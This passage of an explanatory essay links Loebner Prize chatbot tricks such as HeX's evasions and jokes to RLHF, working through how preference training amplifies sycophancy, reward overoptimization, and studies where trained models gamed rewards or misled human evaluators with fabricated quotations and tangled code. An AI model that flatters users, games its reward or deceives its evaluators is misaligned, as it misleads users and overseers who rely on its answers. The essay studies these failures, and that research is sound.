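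In his chapter for Epstein and colleagues, Hutchens says the transcripts showed that personality separated high-ranked partners from low-ranked ones. Judges tended to prefer confederates who had opinions, lost their temper and steered the conversation over those who answered every question without protest. ELIZA turned questions back on the judge, which gave it the wrong kind of personality. Whalen's cleaner mostly waited for the judge to ask something, which would also explain why he got no credit for being a well-developed character.

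Judges preferred rude confederates to polite ones, but both groups understood the conversation, so this does not show that judges would prefer a rude program to a polite one. Platt could be obnoxious and still give an answer that fitted the question, and the relevance of his answers may have mattered more to judges than his rudeness.

Rudeness does suit a program for a different reason. An insult can follow almost anything, while a polite reply has to take some account of what the other person said. Hutchens notes in the same chapter that keyword programs, which tend to ignore what people say to them, are "frustratingly good at arguments". In *How my program passed the Turing Test* (2008), the Irish computer scientist Mark Humphrys similarly credits the success of an ELIZA-like program he put online in 1989 to profanity, relentless aggression and prurient questions. Internet Underground's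 *Invasion of the Internet Imposters* (1996) describes the program's best-known conversation, in which a student in Iowa bragged to it about his love life. The student was an easier target than a judge because he had no reason to suspect a program.

### HeX's eight steps

Hutchens turned all this into a fixed procedure. HeX split the judge's message into sentences and took each one through the following steps.

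1. Look for keywords in the sentence and search a database of written replies for one that has not yet appeared in the conversation.
2. If there is none, check whether the sentence is a trick, such as a sum or a nonsense word, and answer with a joke.
3. If it is not a trick, call MegaHAL, a program that strings words together, and use its sentence if it passes certain tests, such as containing at least two keywords.
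4. If MegaHAL fails, rephrase the judge's own sentence and send it back in one of hundreds of templates.
5. After any successful reply, sometimes introduce a new subject from those in the database.
6. If the judge types nothing, make a joke about the silence.
7. If no step has produced an answer, accuse the judge of bad grammar or something similar.
8. If the jokes and accusations have run out, call MegaHAL again and print whatever it produces.

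Hutchens's chapter for Epstein and colleagues includes a conversation from the contest that shows the procedure at work. A judge apologised for giving offence and asked HeX how old it was. HeX accepted the apology, warned the judge not to do it again, gave its age as 24 and asked for the judge's age. Hutchens does not say which step produced which words, but one can infer this with some confidence. The apology and the question were separate sentences, so each got its own reply. Any judge might ask HeX's age, so step 1 would have found a prewritten answer and HeX would not have needed the later steps.

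The judge's answer, "I'm 21", was harder for HeX to handle. Presumably the database had no reply to it, it was not a trick, and it was too short to give MegaHAL enough keywords. That left step 4, which produced "If you are 21, it's your business, mate!" The same template appears in a test conversation that Hutchens printed before the contest, where HeX tells someone who says they are feeling great that this is their business too. The template works on almost any statement people make about themselves. Its replies have no content, but HeX's persona as a surly Australian makes them sound like attitude.

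Step 5 then added a new subject, and HeX offered a knock-knock joke. The judge didn't much care for knock-knock jokes but told HeX to go on. HeX answered, "No, let me tell you one first", probably because it had matched the words to a stored reply for judges who offer a joke of their own. The reply doesn't fit what the judge said, but it passes for cheek. The joke ended with "Cindy next judge in, please!"

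Hutchens had put the jokes in to use up time. Most people know how a knock-knock joke goes, so a judge who starts one will usually finish it, and Hutchens could script HeX's lines in advance. This one took up three of the judge's turns. Elsewhere in the chapter, he estimates that a program that types slowly enough can limit a judge to about a dozen questions in fifteen minutes, so by that estimate one joke uses up a quarter of them. In the old transcripts, he had seen a program type so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions in a session.

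The trick detector in step 2 is the part aimed most directly at the judges. After the organisers lifted the ban on gibberish, the judges' favourite tests appeared in the transcripts. Hutchens mentions sums, nonsense words and questions run together without spaces, such as "whatisyourname", which are easy for a person to read but hard for a program that separates words by their spaces. HeX only had to detect a test and reply with a joke, as an irritated person might, without solving the sum. The detector could catch only the kinds of trick Hutchens had included, so a new kind would pass through to the later steps.

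### A win, and what it proved

Hutchens wrote his paper before the contest, so the result comes from other sources. Arthur (1996) reported that June in *A-Z of the digital world*, in *The Independent*, that HeX had won in April, and *Internet Underground* also reports that it did best. HeX won as the most human-like program of the year but did not win the $100,000.

A month's work had therefore been enough, as Hutchens predicted. But when he started in February 1996, he already had the records of five contests, going back to 1991, in which other people had tried things and failed. He also had Whalen's post-mortem, Platt's article and a working version of MegaHAL. Hutchens could still say that all this trial and error led nowhere interesting. In his later chapter he calls HeX "a surly ELIZA-clone", although he had avoided ELIZA's code and worked from the transcripts. That is some evidence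 that the judging itself drew authors towards such methods, but it is not strong, because the transcripts were full of programs descended from ELIZA.

Other entrants could use the same method against Hutchens. Most of the following year's programs could both tell and recognise knock-knock jokes, which he took as a sign that entrants cared more about beating each other than about advancing the field. The jokes are a small example of the springs in Shieber's imaginary flying contest. The 1997 winner also addressed Whalen's problem of judges ignoring the topics a program offered. It began every conversation by asking whether the judge had seen a CNN story about a lesbian couple at a White House party, which judges apparently found harder to ignore than Whalen's topic of a missing radio.

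Hutchens entered the contest five times and won only with HeX. His 1997 program, SEPO, came second. In *Introducing MegaHAL*, Hutchens and Alder (1998) call SEPO considerably more powerful than HeX and take its defeat as a sign that the other entrants were improving. In his later chapter for Epstein and colleagues, Hutchens adds a second possible explanation, that simple trickery works better than sophisticated technique, and leaves the choice to the reader. The results cannot show which explanation is right, because the rival programs and the judges both changed from year to year.

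### Programs that learned

HeX was written by hand except for its MegaHAL module, which Hutchens also entered separately in 1996, fully expecting it to come last. That version of MegaHAL used a Markov chain, a table of which words follow which, built from a large amount of text. For each pair of neighbouring words, it recorded which words came next and how often. After "the cat", for example, it might have seen "sat". To write a sentence, it started from one pair, picked the next word at random in proportion to those frequencies, then moved along by one word and did the same again. It also picked out keywords from what the user had typed, changed some of them (so that "you" became "me"), and tried to fit as many as possible into its reply. Hutchens trained it on the transcripts of earlier Loebner contests, which he admits was rather devious.

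The version that Hutchens and Alder describe two years later used two such models. One predicted the next word and the other the previous word, so the program could start from a keyword and build a sentence outwards in both directions. It could produce hundreds of candidate replies per second, and it chose among them with a formula. If the model gives a word *w* the probability P(*w*|*s*) after the sequence *s*, the information in that word is

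$$I(w|s) = -\log_2 P(w|s)$$

MegaHAL printed the reply whose keywords carried the most information, meaning the one that used the judge's words in the most surprising way. A word to which the model gave a probability of one half carries one bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand carries about ten. Hutchens and Alder say that choosing replies this way helps to make them original. It also guards against the fault Hutchens had found most damaging in 1996, because a stock phrase that the model has seen many times scores badly.

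Surprising replies often made no sense, however, and one MegaHAL reply began by proposing to "resolve some of my thumbs". At its best, the program could learn a fact. When a user told it that Roentgen had discovered X-rays and then asked who discovered them, it answered correctly. Hutchens and Alder warn that most of its output was gibberish and that people remembered the few replies that happened to fit.

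The 1998 program's training text included encyclopaedia entries, film and television scripts, lists of quotations, a selection from old contest transcripts, and sentences written to give it a false name, age and occupation. It also learned from visitors to its website, who taught it phrases in French, Japanese and Hebrew, among other languages. One user was annoyed at how much it had learned about his private life. A clergyman spent hours telling it about the love of Jesus, and it replied with blasphemy.

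MegaHAL therefore learned from what people typed, not from whether they approved of its replies. Like a modern assistant, it started from a model that predicts the next word, and its choice among hundreds of candidates looks a little like picking the best of many answers. But it chose using a score that measured surprise and was never adjusted to fit judges' verdicts.

Robby Garner's FRED, which ran in the 1995 contest, automated part of the tuning. FRED compared each sentence with stored phrases and gave the reply attached to the closest one. It also recorded new phrases so that a person could write suitable answers for them later. This let Garner collect failures from ordinary users all year round.

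The 1995 transcript that Hutchens prints shows the weakness of this method. A judge asked whether FRED liked the band Nine Inch Nails. FRED replied that it didn't discuss religion, then that *Star Trek* had most everything, and it agreed that this included Nine Inch Nails. Asked which episode, it answered that it couldn't remember. Asked which series, it answered that he was a pirate, meaning the character Harry Mudd. When the judge eventually pointed out that a human was supposed to be trying to sound human, FRED replied "Yes". Several of these replies fit the line just before them, but the conversation as a whole makes no sense.

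Rollo Carpenter's Jabberwacky relied on a much larger store of utterances. In 2004 it came second to ALICE, a hand-scripted program that won the prize for the third time in five years, according to Grand Text Auto's *Um, Who is saying me won the LOEBNER PRIZE?* (2004). Jabberwacky won the next year with a character named George, according to a reader comment on Grand Text Auto's *It's That Time of Year Again* (2005). Carpenter said in MIT Technology Review's *How to Be Human* (2006) that the software would need at least ten times as many utterances to pass as intelligent, and he had begun working with a Japanese firm to get them from call centres. John Barnden, an AI researcher who judged that year's contest, thought this statistical approach was worth trying but would not be easy.

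Stored sentences written by people are each likely to sound human, but they come from different people and can contradict one another. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*, by a former confederate, describes replies assembled from fragments of stored conversations, which make sense locally but don't hold together over time. One bot told the author that it was happily married and later that it was still looking for love. A judge has to remember the first statement to notice the contradiction, and a short conversation gives the program few chances to contradict itself.

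### Few rounds, few judges and no score

Program authors got one result a year, from very few judges. A Salon article (1997) by a writer who had been a confederate in 1996 and a judge the next year describes a contest with five judges, five programs and one human, so each program got five opinions. In 2010 skwilcox, who wrote the winning program, Suzette, reported on Slashdot that it had led one judge to vote for it over a human, and added that the judge had perhaps confused himself. One vote like that gave an author little basis for revising a program's rules for the next year.

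The kind of judge that authors had to tune for also changed. According to Hutchens, all of the 1995 judges worked in the computer industry, and most were computer journalists. Two years later Loebner told Salon's writer that technical expertise was not required and that her lack of experience could even be a plus. Rules written to fool computer journalists might not have helped with her. The format changed too. In *My Loebner Prize Contest 2009 Reflections*, the developer of a program called Chip recalls being excited that the contest was going back to the earlier format, for which he had trained it.

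Program authors who studied only the transcripts would miss some of what influenced the judges. In the 2002 contest, three programs reached the judges through a web interface that Garner had written, which delayed each reply by about as long as a person would take to type it. Garner reports in his chapter for Epstein and colleagues that these programs ranked above the stand-alone ones quite consistently. He had an interest in saying so, and three programs are not many, but the claim is plausible.

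The result also did not show which rule had won HeX the prize. HeX avoided repetition, gave long answers, gave angry replies, detected trick questions and told jokes, all for the first time in the same contest. Any of these could have been responsible, and one or two may have hurt its chances. To find out, Hutchens would have needed many conversations with and without each feature, and judges to rate them. He had only a few acquaintances. He says that HeX fooled several PhD students who knew it was a program, but that is not much of a test.

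Later organisers gave authors more detailed feedback. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) lists eleven programs' answers to a set of questions, with a score for each answer. One program, Aidan, got 2 for saying that it was nice to meet the questioner, and 0 for replying "really, tell me more" when asked whether it consented to a recording of the conversation. An author could see which evasion had failed, but the scores covered only answers already given, so there was no way to score a better reply written afterwards. That would have required a second program to predict the scores, as a reward model does in preference training.

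## How preference training amplifies what raters reward

Simple algebra is enough to calculate how far a reward model's scores move a language model when raters only slightly favor the wrong answer.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer $y$ has a number $r(y)$, its reward, and the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

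$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

The sign $\succ$ stands for "beats", and $e$ is the constant 2.718. Two answers with the same reward each win half of their comparisons. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88 per cent. Solving for the difference turns a winning percentage into a reward gap:

$$r(y) - r(y') = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

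If raters prefer one answer 62 per cent of the time, the gap between the two scores is $\log(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.5. Raters never state these scores, so developers adjust the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula. Adding ten points to every score would not change the predicted choices, because only the gaps count.

### Reward against distance

A developer who maximized reward and nothing else would end up with a model that always gives the top-scoring answer, however strange it is. The usual objective therefore includes a cost for moving away from the base model, the one that training starts from:

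$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ is the trained model. For a given question, each assigns a probability to every possible answer. The first term is the average reward of the trained model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the trained model's answers, and it is zero when the two models are the same. The number $\beta$ sets how much reward counts relative to this distance, so it measures optimization pressure. When $\beta$ is small, the trained model stays close to the base model.

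This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, and dividing by the total, $Z$, makes the probabilities add up to one. We can rearrange this solution to express $r(y)$ in terms of the answer's probabilities before and after training, then substitute it into the objective. For any model $\pi$, the objective becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$. The first term is the same for every $\pi$, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$. Real training algorithms only approximate this result.

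Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model agrees with it 30 per cent of the time and corrects it 70 per cent of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time, so agreeing answers have a reward of 0.5 and corrections 0. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the agreeing share by $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, which gives 0.49 against 0.70 for corrections. Dividing by the total gives an agreement rate of 41 per cent. The rate rises to 54 per cent at $\beta = 2$ and 76 per cent at $\beta = 4$.

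The raters in this example were close to evenly split. A model that reproduced their split would agree 62 per cent of the time, but in the solution, agreement approaches 100 per cent as $\beta$ grows.

### Which behaviours grow

The example is a special case of a theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Let $g(y)$ be any measurable feature of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the average of $g$ by

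$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training increases a behaviour if it tends to accompany high reward among the answers the base model would have written. Raters need not like the behaviour itself. If agreeing answers also tend to be warmer, and raters like warmth, training increases agreement. Hutchens relied on a similar link when he gave HeX a strong personality.

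For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the change is

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the share of the base model's answers that have the feature, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among those answers, and $m_0$ is the average among the rest. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the base model is undecided and close to zero when it nearly always does the same thing. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model that is sure of its facts, whatever the user thinks, has almost nothing to amplify. In the example, a base model that agreed 1 per cent of the time would reach about 7 per cent at $\beta = 4$. That is far below 76 per cent but still seven times the starting rate.

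Under weak pressure, comparing average rewards is enough to predict the direction of change. Under strong pressure, the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring answers, which can reverse that direction. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections get 0 and the tenth, which is unusually well put, gets 3. The average correction gets only 0.3, so weak training increases agreement. Once $\beta$ passes about 0.93, the well-put corrections have enough weight to push agreement below its starting rate. Conversely, even if a reward model favours corrections on average, strong pressure may increase agreement when a few very flattering answers score highly enough.

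### Taking the best of N

Developers can also use a reward model without training anything. In best-of-N selection, the base model writes $N$ answers and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than $y$. If there are no ties, selection changes the average of $g$ by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

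The term $U^{N-1}$ is the chance that none of the other $N-1$ answers beats this one. In the example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the user sees a correction only when all $N$ answers are corrections. With $N = 4$, this happens 24 per cent of the time ($0.7^4$), so the user sees an agreeing answer 76 per cent of the time, the same as at $\beta = 4$.

The two methods match here only by coincidence, because best-of-N uses the order of the rewards and ignores their size. If raters preferred the agreeing answer only 51 per cent of the time, the reward gap would be 0.04, and training at $\beta = 4$ would bring agreement to 33 per cent, while the best of 4 would still agree 76 per cent of the time. Real rewards also vary for many reasons unrelated to agreement. That variation would outweigh a gap of 0.04, so best-of-N would amplify agreement much less in practice than in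 this simplified case.

### The raters' part

Both methods magnify a lean towards agreement that is already in the rewards. Shapira and colleagues trace this lean to comparisons in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they convert the agreeing answer's chance of winning into a reward gap, as in the 62 per cent example, and average the gaps. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward exactly when the average gap is positive.

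The share of comparisons that agreeing answers win can wrongly predict whether preference training will increase sycophancy. Suppose four-fifths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 70 per cent of the time, and the remaining fifth, which are absurdly obsequious, win only 3 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 57 per cent of the comparisons, but their average reward is slightly below that of the corrections because the obsequious ones lose so heavily. An auditor who checked only the win rate would expect sycophancy to grow, but weak training would slightly reduce it.

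The formula can also fit raters' preferences badly. It gives each answer one number, so if raters slightly prefer C to A and strongly prefer D to C, it implies that they prefer D to A even more strongly. Raters might break this rule by judging one pair on tone and another on accuracy. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the average gap favours agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07.

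Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A rater who doesn't share the user's belief may still find an agreeing answer kinder. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief and think the correction is wrong. The second reason would matter most when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than using separate raters.

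Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that independent errors, such as those from random carelessness, tend to cancel as the data grow, while errors in the same direction do not. With 10,000 comparisons, chance moves a measured win rate by about half a percentage point, and with a million by about a twentieth of a point. If tired or distressed raters all lean two points towards the more soothing answer, that lean remains at either size. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that working conditions can cause such a shift and propose a way to test this, but they have not yet measured one.

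*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three public collections of people's choices between answers, including votes from the leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. This is evidence against the idea that raters reward flattery everywhere. Preference training can still amplify false agreement, because the effect works question by question and needs only some questions on which false agreement scores well.

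### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues looked for such questions. They took factual questions from existing tests and added a user's opinion. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and says they think so but aren't sure. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human choices and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

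Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. This share was similar for the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Increasing $N$ in best-of-$N$ sampling produced more agreement on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less on the others. The base model also became more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning.

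The answers came from two different sets of instructions, so the supportive ones may have been more encouraging or less hedged as well as more agreeable. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts are also odd tests of a false belief, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The 30 to 40 per cent figure is the share of prompts on which the reward favoured agreement. It does not measure how far training would move a model, which depends on the size of the reward gap and on how undecided the base model is. On the other 60 to 70 per cent, the reward favoured correction, so stronger optimisation should make a model more truthful there. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on the balance between these effects, so the figure alone does not imply the rise in sycophancy seen in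 the fully trained model.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. If $A(y)$ is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 otherwise, the corrected reward is $r(y) - \lambda A(y)$, with

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which equals the whole gap, and the model goes back to agreeing 30 per cent of the time. They prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the base model, this one is closest to the model that uncorrected training would have produced. The penalty blocks the growth in sycophancy while changing the other effects of training as little as possible.

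The correction does nothing about the 30 per cent that was there at the start. Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every question is also impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value, which keeps agreement level on average but lets it rise on some questions and fall on others. Obtaining $A$ is harder. Developers need to know which users hold false beliefs, and they need a program that can detect agreement, including agreement by leaving out awkward facts. That program would itself be a proxy, so training against it would favour whatever agreement it failed to detect, much as new kinds of trick question got past Hutchens's detector. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, although they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

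### Overoptimization

The reward model here predicted the raters' choices perfectly, so the trouble came from the raters' own bias. Collecting more of the same choices would only have made the model match that bias more closely. Real reward models also make mistakes about what raters would choose. The contests did not have this second source of error, because human judges scored every program that competed.

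*Overoptimization* is the point in training, or in selection, beyond which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers. The base model gives the first two 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature that the third answer has in abundance, which gives rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. In ordinary use the reward looks sound, since it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third hardly ever appears. Multiplying by the exponential weights gives these results:

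| $\beta$ | Share of the third answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |

The values of $\beta$ are large because the rewards are close together, and only the product of $\beta$ and a reward gap matters. At first, training mostly replaces the second answer with the first, and quality improves. Once the second answer is almost gone, training can raise the reward further only by making the third answer more common.

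Preference training can amplify even very rare labelling errors. In the talk *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2023), the researcher He He described a reward model that scored completed Sudoku grids by how likely they were to be valid. In 0.05 per cent of its training examples, an invalid grid ending in 7 was labelled "valid". The reward model was still 99.3 per cent accurate, but after reinforcement learning, more than 80 per cent of the grids ended in 7, and most of those were invalid. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an older case in which a reward model gave unusually high scores to descriptions of wedding parties. The language model trained on those scores steered every text to a wedding, whatever the prompt. Whimsical conversation likewise worked for Weintraub whatever the judge typed, but he had chosen that subject himself.

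### The curves of 2022

Measuring overoptimization with people would take an enormous number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead of human raters. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and used those labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold model, treating its scores as the truth.

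With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in gold reward followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $b$ how fast the damage builds up. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. Best-of-N has a known divergence, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so these values of $d$ can be converted into numbers of answers. If the gain had fallen to zero at $N = 60{,}000$, quality would have peaked at about $N = 32$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted their results up to 60,000.

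Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at about the same KL divergence from their starting points. Adding a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on gold scores as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings.

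They also considered why quality falls instead of levelling off. If the learned reward were the true reward plus random noise of equal spread, only half of every point gained would be real. Noise of this kind slows improvement but cannot reverse it. For quality to fall, the reward model has to be wrong about the kinds of answer that training leads to. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, so it scores length highly even for answers longer than any in that data.

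### What later work has changed

The rise and fall now looks like one possible outcome among several. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that, depending on the conditions, best-of-N style selection can also improve quality steadily, reduce it from the start, or reduce it and then improve it. The paper also points out that a reward model that overrates every answer equally does no harm, because the ranking is unchanged.

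Training can go wrong almost from the start, as it did for the legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026). Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the model's learned reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent. Those accuracy figures come from only 84 test questions, but a comparison on 320 questions also showed a decline. After training, 141 answers that had been right were wrong, and only 4 had gone from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

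The problem also occurs without a reward model. Some developers now adjust the language model directly from raters' choices, most often with a method called direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar rises and falls in quality with these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

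Retraining the reward model on fresh choices helps, but each additional round adds less. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final quality. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

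Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much preference data is needed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

The square root arises because the highest value in a large set of random draws from a bell curve rises very slowly as the set grows. The best of 10,000 draws is only about one and a half times as far above average as the best of 100. The rule also implies that $K$ should grow in step with $\log M$, since a smaller allowance wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. If improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons increases it by about 41 per cent.

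To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Improvement proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted the results badly. It was harder to distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, and impossible for the smallest reward model. The pattern held when they added enough random noise to reverse a third of the choices. Because those reversals were independent, this suggests that the pattern would hold with careless raters, but it does not show that it would hold with raters who share a bias. They also selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model, and they list training and human raters as the next things to try.

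Gao and colleagues named a similar gap as the main limitation of their work. Their gold model is right by definition, so their curves leave out cases where a person picks an answer that only appears to be what they wanted.

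## Convincing errors and pleasing agreement

In an early experiment in preference training in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs by showing people pairs of short clips of the programs' behaviour and asking which clip came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to the raters to be holding the object.

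In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors clips of one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that a rater had a 10 per cent chance of answering at random. This accounts for lapses of attention but not for the robot hand, because everyone watching through that camera would make the same mistake.

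OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the same raters to judge. The 1991 Loebner committee had instead made judging harder by banning trickery, which ruled out the questions that would have shown judges whether they were talking to a person or a program.

Human choices also worked very well as a source of reward in these experiments when people could see what they were judging. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, and the result was more elegant than a backflip trained on a formula that the researchers spent two hours writing. In the racing game Enduro, raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, and the program did better than one trained on the game's own score.

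### Measuring the raters along with the model

Written answers are harder to judge because a rater can read the whole text and still not know whether it is true. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues separately measured whether an answer was correct, whether a person thought it was correct, and what reward it earned in training.

They used two tasks. QuALITY is a set of questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

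Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, against two different reward models. The "task-specific" one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the "general" one on 38,716 votes from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward agreed with individual evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

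After training, people judged the answers. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them, and the programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read, so no reader could finish one in three minutes.

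| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the study, reports a change of −1.8 points in the setting where approval rose by 9.4. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare two wrong answers to the same question. In the first setting, evaluators of the trained model were wrong more than half the time on these questions.

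Error rates rose for 71 per cent of evaluators in the first setting, 76 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the third, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced this result. The evaluators also put no less effort into judging the trained model's output. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result has the weakest statistical support of the three because it had only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05.

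### How the wrong answers got through

On a question about open-access journals, both versions of the model chose the wrong answer. The untrained version argued for it in general terms. The trained version produced what looked like quotations, with figures in millions and billions of dollars, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. An evaluator accepted the answer because of the "statement and statistics". Both versions invented evidence, but the untrained version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators found the trained version's more convincing.

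Training also made the arguments more consistent. In one case the untrained model switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and its evaluator noticed. The trained model defended the same answer throughout. Its reasoning still contained errors, such as mistaken claims about cause and effect, but they were harder to see.

On programming tasks, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, the small named pieces of code that make a program easier to read. Evaluators couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, and its evaluator easily found the bug because the code was clear. Evaluators also tended to check first for one common bug, reading past the end of a list, and the trained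 model made that mistake less often.

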